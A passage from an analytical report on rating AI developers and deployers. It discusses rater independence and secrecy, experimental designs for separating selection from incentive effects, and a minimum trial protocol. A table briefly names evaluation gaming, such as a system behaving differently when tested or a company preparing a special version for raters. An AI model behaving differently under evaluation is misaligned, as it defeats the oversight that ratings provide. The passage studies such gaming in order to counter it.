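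An unpaid rater can still depend on the developer it rates. Anthropic paid METR nothing for its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, but METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026). Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR (2026) disclosed the same editing arrangement for Mythos 5.2 in November. Readers can take a disclosed arrangement into account, but they can't see what the edits changed. A rater should have final control of its text and publish the developer's objections beside it.

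### What secrecy costs the companies being rated

| Countermeasure | Gaming it makes harder | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced tests of the version customers use | Preparing a special version or behaving differently for a test | Technical mistakes that the company could have pointed out beforehand |
| Secret tasks, replaced regularly | Preparing only for known tasks | Scores that are harder to challenge and to compare over time |
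| Audits of incident records | Hiding incidents | Access to customers' private data |
| Penalties for concealment | Hiding incidents | Less searching, and possible punishment for honest mistakes |

Rated companies have long complained about secrecy. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Firms Issue Principles for Cyber Risk Ratings Used by Insurers* (2017) reports that JPMorgan's security chief objected that rating firms used proprietary methods and hadn't been open about how they produced their scores. Such secrecy can leave a company unable to find and correct a mistake in its score, even when the low score has lost it a contract.

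In June 2017, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published principles for raters, supported by the rating firms Bitsight, SecurityScorecard and RiskRecon and dozens of other companies. Under these principles, a rater should let a company see its own score and the data that changed it, even if the company is not a customer. The company should be able to challenge the score, and the rater should mark it as disputed until they resolve the matter. Raters should also show how well their models have performed, give notice before changing their methods, and not let commercial agreements affect a score.

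Most of these demands would improve a rating. No current rating of AI developers meets the demand for evidence of past performance. But full openness about the data would reveal secret test tasks, and advance notice of every change would help companies prepare. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also warns that sudden changes disrupt the risk models of customers who rely on ratings. After such a change, an insurer can't tell whether a developer's score fell because the system got worse or because the new tasks were harder.

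A rater could meet most of these objections by publishing its methods and keeping only its current tasks secret. If it replaced a quarter of the tasks every three months, it could use the rest to compare scores before and after each change. It could publish the retired tasks with each company's results, so companies could find mistakes within about a year. A company that needed a faster answer could appeal to an independent reviewer who had access to the current tasks. Neither the company nor the rater should be able to dismiss the reviewer.

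Under the Chamber's principles, raters also should not publicise an individual organisation's rating. Companies reasonably worry that a low score could attract attackers. But in the US spam experiment, private reports had no effect, while public ones led the heaviest spammers to send less. A rating of AI developers that followed this rule might lose much of its influence over them. A better compromise would be to publish the scores but withhold the details of a flaw until the developer has had time to fix it.

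## Designing a study that separates selection from incentive among AI developers

If companies that accept a rating have half as many AI incidents as companies that decline one, the rating may still have caused none of the difference. Careful companies expect good scores, so they have more reason to accept. Companies that expect to improve may also accept earlier than others. A company that plans to replace an unreliable AI agent in March has reason to wait until then to accept a rating, and its incidents will fall just as the rating begins. A difference-in-differences analysis would count this improvement as an effect of the rating. More data of the same kind wouldn't separate selection from incentive, because both would produce the same correlation.

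Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, found a correlation of this kind in 480 AI incidents. The EU AI Act's monitoring requirement was at least partly met in 87.5% of the incidents detected by a company's own monitoring, compared with 5.3% of those detected by outsiders. Only 24 incidents were detected internally, and the researchers acknowledge that companies with internal monitoring may be better run in general. Their test for compliance also took into account how each incident was detected, so some of the correlation results from how they measured compliance.

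Five designs can do better, though only the first three let the researcher decide by chance who gets rated and when.

### Score everyone and publish a random half

In the simplest trial, a rater scores every company from outside, so no company has to volunteer. The rater publishes a randomly chosen half of the scores, keeps the rest secret, and counts incidents in both groups over the following year. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is an incentive effect. The spam experiments used much the same design.

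Nobody can react to the scores in the secret half, so researchers can also use them to test how well the rating predicts harm when it has no influence on harm. One trial can therefore test both prediction and behaviour change.

Researchers have used this design for factory pollution in the Indian state of Maharashtra. According to J-PAL's *Increasing the Transparency of Environmental Regulation in India*, they randomly chose about half of 700 plants and publicised their emissions through a website, advertisements and press briefings. They then followed all the plants for about six months. According to IGC's *Clearing the air*, they also planned to show some plants their star ratings privately, to separate the effect of knowing their own rating from the effect of public pressure. J-PAL lists the results as forthcoming.

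The design relies on companies with secret scores behaving as they would without the rating, but they may hear about it and start preparing. The design also withholds warnings from the customers of half the companies. The rater could tell every company privately about dangerous flaws, but the trial would then measure only the effect of publicity.

### Start the ratings in random order

If withholding scores permanently is unacceptable, the rater can eventually rate every company and randomise only the starting dates. Companies still waiting serve as the comparison group. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial.

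*Monitoring Industrial Pollution in India* (Sudarshan 2023) describes a similar trial of devices that continuously measured smoke in factory chimneys and sent the readings to the regulator. The sample was 373 plants in the city of Surat. After a pilot at 11 of them, the researchers randomly divided the rest into three groups that had to install the devices at different times. They had considered a conventional trial, but it would have required a long pause after the first half of the plants installed the devices, and the government wouldn't accept the delay.

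Average particle levels fell from 338 to 185 milligrams per cubic metre, but pollution also fell at the plants without the devices. A before-and-after comparison would therefore have made the devices look successful. The devices reduced levels by an estimated 19 milligrams per cubic metre, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 75 to an increase of 37, so a large benefit is still possible. However, an analysis using logarithms, which limits the influence of a few very dirty plants, makes a reduction of more than about 13% from the devices unlikely.

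The regulator sent text messages and letters to plants with high readings, but plants with monitoring devices were no more likely than the others to receive a legal notice. So the trial mostly tested monitoring without serious consequences. A trial of AI ratings could fail in the same way if no insurer or customer used the scores.

Plants may also have cut their pollution before their turn came, which would hide an effect. Sudarshan couldn't check this. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* advises that participants ideally shouldn't know their starting date, but acknowledges that they often want time to prepare.

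The analysis must also allow for time, as *Introducing the new CONSORT extension for stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials* stresses, because more of the treated observations come late in the trial. Suppose a rating has no effect, but better models reduce each company's quarterly incidents from 10 to 9, 8 and 7 over four quarters. Three equal groups of companies start being rated in the second, third and fourth quarters. The unrated observations average 9.3 incidents and the rated ones 7.7, so the rating seems to prevent 18% of incidents. Comparing companies only within the same quarter removes this error.

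### Switch monitoring on and off

A rater could also monitor each company during randomly chosen periods and compare them with the same company's unmonitored periods. Permanent differences between companies would not affect this comparison, so the study would need fewer companies. But the design assumes that the effect of monitoring disappears soon after monitoring stops.

Suppose a company has 5 incidents a week while monitored and normally 7 when it isn't, but its staff stay careful for two weeks after monitoring ends. If the rater turns monitoring on or off every four weeks, the unmonitored periods average 6 incidents a week, and the estimated effect is 1 instead of 2. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) shows that with lingering effects like these, the error of the standard method can't shrink faster than 1/∛*T*, where *T* is the length of the experiment. Halving the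 error therefore requires an experiment at least eight times as long, rather than four times as long at the usual rate of 1/√*T*.

Discarding the observations just after each switch helps a lot. In the example, dropping the first two weeks of every period gives the correct answer of 2. Longer periods also reduce the problem, but they leave fewer switches, so an outside change is more likely to coincide with one. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) treats this trade-off as the central choice in such experiments.

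Switching monitoring on and off is a good way to study its effect on habits, such as how carefully staff review an agent's work, but not its effect on repairs. If monitoring leads a developer to fix a flaw, the flaw stays fixed when monitoring stops, so comparing periods with and without monitoring misses the benefit.

### Compare systems on either side of a grade boundary

When ratings are already public and nobody will agree to a lottery, a researcher can still use the grade cutoffs. If a score of 70 earns a B and 69 earns a C, the researcher can compare later incidents at systems that scored 69 and 70 to see what the better grade does, because those systems probably differ mainly by luck.

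*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) used a boundary like this to study the US workplace safety regulator. From 2009, the regulator issued a press release about a workplace if the penalties from an inspection exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. It didn't apply the cutoff strictly, and crossing it raised the chance of a press release by only 25 to 30 percentage points, so simply comparing workplaces on either side would understate the effect of publicity.

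The method fails if anyone can deliberately move a score across the boundary. The standard check is to plot the distribution of scores and look for bunching just above the boundary. Johnson found none, probably because the regulator had never announced the cutoff. Makofske (2025), in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?*, reports suspicious bunching in Los Angeles restaurant scores at 90 points, the minimum for an A. When a new rule put grades at stake in more inspections, inspectors became 46% more likely to record the milder version of a violation in those inspections. Appeals can cause the same problem. Maxwell School's *Rothbart paper on resolving disputes in NYC's restaurant grading initiative* describes a study of 222,527 inspection records in which the outcomes of restaurants' appeals were highly sensitive to small differences in score near a grade boundary. A study of AI grades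 should therefore use scores from before any appeal.

Even without bunching, the result applies only to systems near the boundary. It also compares a better grade with a worse one, so it can't show what would happen without grades.

### Follow a mandate that reaches some companies first

If a law requires ratings in one place, or for companies of one size, before others, researchers can use difference-in-differences, with the companies not yet covered as the comparison group. The American law on truckers' hours allowed this kind of comparison.

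The press releases that Johnson studied would allow another comparison. The regulator's offices in New England and the Southeast had used a $40,000 cutoff for years, while most other regions issued very few press releases. In 2009, the national office told every region to use a cutoff, and publicity rose sharply in the other regions but only slightly in those two.

The usual assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount is doubtful if legislators start with the companies they consider most dangerous, or if the law imposes other duties at the same time. Companies may also act before the law takes effect. The comparison is even harder for AI because a developer that changes its model to satisfy one state will often sell the same model everywhere, including to the companies in the comparison group.

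### The South African loan experiment

Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, showed how to measure selection and incentives in a single experiment with a South African lender that typically charged 200% a year. Lenders have long worried that high interest rates attract riskier borrowers, which is a selection effect, and also weaken borrowers' incentive to repay. Either would increase defaults, so varying the rate alone can't distinguish them.

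The lender sent letters to 57,533 former clients in 2003, and the experiment randomised three things:

- The letter offered an interest rate, which ranged from the client's normal rate (up to 11.75% a month) down to 3.25%.
- After a client had applied and a loan officer had approved the loan, software revealed the actual rate. For 41% of clients it was lower than the offer, and it was never higher.
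- Once the paperwork was complete, 47% of clients learned that they would keep the low rate on future loans for a year if they repaid on time.

In all, 5,028 people (8.7%) applied, and 4,348 got loans.

To find the selection effect, Karlan and Zinman compared borrowers who had the same actual rate but had responded to different offers. Their incentives to repay were the same, so any difference in repayment came from who had applied. To find the incentive effect, they compared borrowers who had responded to the same offer but ended up with different terms. The regression was

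*Y*ᵢ = α + β₁*offer*ᵢ + β₂*contract*ᵢ + β₃*future*ᵢ + γ*x*ᵢ + εᵢ

where *Y*ᵢ is a measure of default, *offer*ᵢ and *contract*ᵢ are the two interest rates, and *future*ᵢ is 1 for clients promised cheap future loans. *x*ᵢ covers the client's risk category, branch and mailing date. β₁ captures selection, while β₂ and β₃ capture incentives.

The method works only if the better terms came as a surprise. Karlan and Zinman checked that the rates revealed later were unrelated to clients' decisions to apply or loan officers' decisions to approve. Every approved client took the loan.

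The promise of cheap future loans reduced default by 13% to 21%, depending on the measure. The interest rate charged on the current loan had little clear effect. Clients offered higher rates defaulted more in all eight versions of the analysis, but never significantly, so the evidence for selection was weak. All the clients had repaid earlier loans well, and Karlan and Zinman note that a lender may face more selection among new clients.

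An insurer could copy the experiment with deployers of AI agents. It would invite them to accept a rating in return for a discount of either 5% or 15%, chosen at random. After they signed, it would raise the discount to 15% for a random half of those who had accepted 5%. Comparing these companies with those offered 15% from the start would measure selection. Separately, the insurer would tell a random half of all participants that a good score would also lower next year's premium. Comparing the two halves would measure the incentive effect. The surprise changes should only improve the terms, since recruiting companies with mild terms and then imposing harsh ones would be unfair. If the insurer repeated the changes every year, companies would come to expect them.

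### Dividing the gap between volunteers and decliners

Karlan and Zinman couldn't observe whether people who never borrowed would have defaulted. A rater may be able to count incidents at companies that decline a rating, which would allow a simpler experiment. The rater invites companies to volunteer, then rates only a random half of the volunteers. Both halves get the same sign-up discount, so the discount doesn't explain any difference between them. The results in the table are invented. An agent-month is one AI agent running for one month.

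| Group | Incidents per 1,000 agent-months |
|---|---|
| Declined the rating | 10 |
| Volunteered, but left unrated at random | 7 |
| Volunteered and rated | 5 |

The raw gap between rated companies and decliners is 5, which divides as

10 − 5 = (10 − 7) + (7 − 5) = 3 + 2

The selection effect is 3, the difference between volunteers and decliners when neither group had a rating. The incentive effect is 2. Jin and Vasserman had to infer a similar split for drivers from what happened after monitoring ended, because they had no equivalent of the unrated volunteers that the lottery provides here.

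The 3 may include more than lasting differences in safety. If volunteers repaired their agents while waiting for the lottery, both halves of the volunteers would benefit, and the repairs would count as selection even though the prospect of a rating caused them. Karlan and Zinman's experiment similarly can't separate borrowers who are risky by nature from those who already plan to make less effort. A rater could check for early repairs by comparing the volunteers' incidents before and after the invitation.

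A government can't use the incentive effect of 2 to predict what compulsory ratings would achieve, because the effect was measured only among companies that wanted a rating. Suppose 30% of companies volunteer. With no ratings, the average would be 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 10 = 9.1 incidents. The average under compulsory ratings depends on how the decliners respond, which the experiment didn't measure.

| Decliners' response to compulsory rating | Decliners' incidents | Average for all companies |
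|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 8.5 |
| Same fall as volunteers (2) | 8 | 7.1 |
| Same proportional fall as volunteers (29%) | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| Rise of 1, as they take more unmonitored risks | 11 | 9.2 |

Compulsory ratings could therefore prevent more than a quarter of incidents or slightly increase their number, and all four cases are consistent with the same trial. Ratings might also work differently once every company has one, because a good score would no longer make a company stand out and a bad score would be harder to hide.

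To fill the gap, a regulator would have to require ratings of a random sample of all companies, willing or not. It could first ask each company whether they would have volunteered to be rated. *Incorporating Participants' Welfare into Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (2022) describes medical trials that record patients' preferences before assigning treatment, so that researchers can estimate the treatment's effect separately for patients who would have chosen it. *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* (2023) warns that stated preferences may not be true ones. A company might say it welcomes ratings just to please the regulator, so the regulator should make clear that the answer won't affect which companies are selected or anything else.

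### Why nine developers are too few

If a lottery chose four of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index for a rating, there would be 20 pairs of one rated and one unrated developer. A rank-based test would be significant at the 5% level only if the rated developer did better in at least 19 of the 20 pairs. The lottery would also have a one-in-six chance of putting OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the same group, which would make the groups hard to compare. Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues (2015), in *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?*, recommend matching similar participants before the lottery when there are few participants, but OpenAI has no close match outside the top three.

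| Unit | Number available | What the trial could show | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | About nine | Changes in training and release decisions | Too few |
| AI product | Hundreds | Changes in design and safeguards | Companies may move effort from unrated products to rated ones |
| Deployer | Thousands | Changes in permissions, human review and monitoring | Many use the same models |
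| One agent deployment | Several per deployer | Changes to that agent's settings | One safety team may look after rated and unrated agents |

Deployers are probably the best unit for the lottery because there are many of them and each makes its own decisions about permissions and review. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) mentions a list of more than 600 agent products and cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. The researchers can still count incidents for each agent, as long as the lottery assigns whole companies.

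A trial of deployers doesn't show what developers would do, however. To learn that, a rater could randomise which of each developer's flaws count towards its public score. For example, the rater might find 40 flaws in a developer's products, report all of them privately, and include a random 20 in the score. If the developer fixed those 20 faster, the score would have changed its priorities. But the developer might have taken engineers away from the other 20, so the rater should also check whether total repairs rose, perhaps by comparing them with earlier periods.

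### Rivals, shared models and other causes

Even in a randomised trial, ratings can affect unrated companies, as the US spam experiment suggested. Johnson found that a press release about one workplace led to 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres. In a draft of the paper, Johnson conservatively estimated that the regulator would need at least 40 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The estimate in the published version, Johnson (2020), is 210.

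An experiment that used those neighbours as its comparison group would have missed most of the benefit. In the invented example, if unrated volunteers improved from 7 incidents to 6 because their rivals had ratings, the measured incentive effect would be 1 incident instead of 2. To reduce this problem, a rater could assign whole industries or regions to the same group. It could also rate none of the companies in some industries, half in others and all in the rest. Comparing unrated companies in the half-rated industries with those in the unrated industries would show how much ratings affect rivals.

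Shared models cause a different problem. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. In a forecasting experiment, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that errors by agents on the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. With *N* agents and a correlation of ρ, the number of independent agents that would be equally informative is

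*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

so ten agents were worth only about 1.4. Harmful incidents may be less correlated than forecasting errors, but using different models won't remove the problem entirely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

The remedy is to hold a separate lottery among the deployers of each model to decide who is rated. If a faulty update to Claude then causes extra incidents, it affects rated and unrated Claude deployers about equally, so most of its effect cancels out when we compare them. The same applies to new laws, cheaper models and waves of attacks, provided they affect both groups alike. But if rated deployers persuade Anthropic to make Claude safer, unrated Claude deployers benefit too, and the trial will understate the effect of the ratings.

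### Counting incidents without using the score

The study can't use the score itself to measure harm, because companies can game it and raters change its criteria. Wan and colleagues, for example, kept only 9 of their 100 transparency indicators unchanged between 2024 and 2025.

Incident reports are better, but a rating can change how many incidents people find. Suppose rated companies have 5 incidents and unrated ones have 7, as in the example. If rated companies monitor their agents more closely and detect 90% of incidents, while unrated ones detect 60%, they will record 4.5 and 4.2 incidents respectively. The rating would appear to increase incidents even though it prevented 29% of them.

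Publicity might also affect how often employees report problems. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, use the same workplace-safety press releases to study whether publicity changes the number of whistleblower tips. Johnson avoided this problem when measuring compliance by using only inspections the regulator had planned in advance and excluding those that followed a complaint or an accident.

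In Surat, only the treated plants had continuous readings, so the researchers measured every plant by hand. But at one plant, the continuous readings dropped during a manual inspection and rose again afterwards. If the same happened at many plants in both groups, the manual tests could have missed a real difference between them on ordinary days.

For AI agents, the same auditors should search the same share of logs at rated and unrated companies, without advance notice and without knowing which companies have ratings. Unrated companies would have to agree to this before the lottery. The audits might also make unrated companies more careful, in which case the trial would measure the effect of adding a rating to an audit. Companies that decline to enter the lottery are unlikely to open their logs, so any comparison with them would have to rely on insurance claims or harms that outsiders can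 see.

### A minimum protocol

The table describes a trial of the incentive effect among volunteers. *The stepped wedge trial design*, a review of medical studies, calls for registering such trials and raises concerns about assessors who know which participants got the treatment, and both points apply here.

| Item | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Registered outcome | One type of harm, such as data that an agent deletes or discloses without permission, per 1,000 agent-months; a public definition and analysis plan before the lottery |
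| Unit | The deployer, with all its agents in the same group |
| Comparison | Volunteers rated at random against volunteers left unrated, with a separate lottery for each main model and industry; every company stays in its original group for the analysis, even if it drops out |
| Duration | At least 12 months of ratings, with incidents counted from the day of the lottery |
| Stopping rule | One early analysis after six months, with the threshold fixed in advance |

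About 1,000 volunteer companies with ten agents each would be a sensible target. If the true rates are 7 and 5, and the standard deviation of companies' rates equals the average, a year-long trial needs roughly 670 companies for an 80% chance of a significant result. The other 330 or so allow for dropouts and for incidents with a shared cause. If only 8.7% of companies accept, as in South Africa, the rater would have to invite about 11,500. A year also leaves time to see whether the effect fades, as it seemed to in the Asian spam experiment.

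The study needs a stopping rule because a rater that keeps checking the results can stop when chance makes the rating look effective. With ten evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% level, a rating with no effect has about a 19% chance of looking significant at least once. With one check halfway through, the rater can keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5% by stopping early only if the *p*-value is below 0.005, and otherwise requiring a value below 0.048 at the end. If auditors find an agent that is about to cause serious harm, they should warn the company immediately, whichever group the company is in, and record the warning as a separate outcome.
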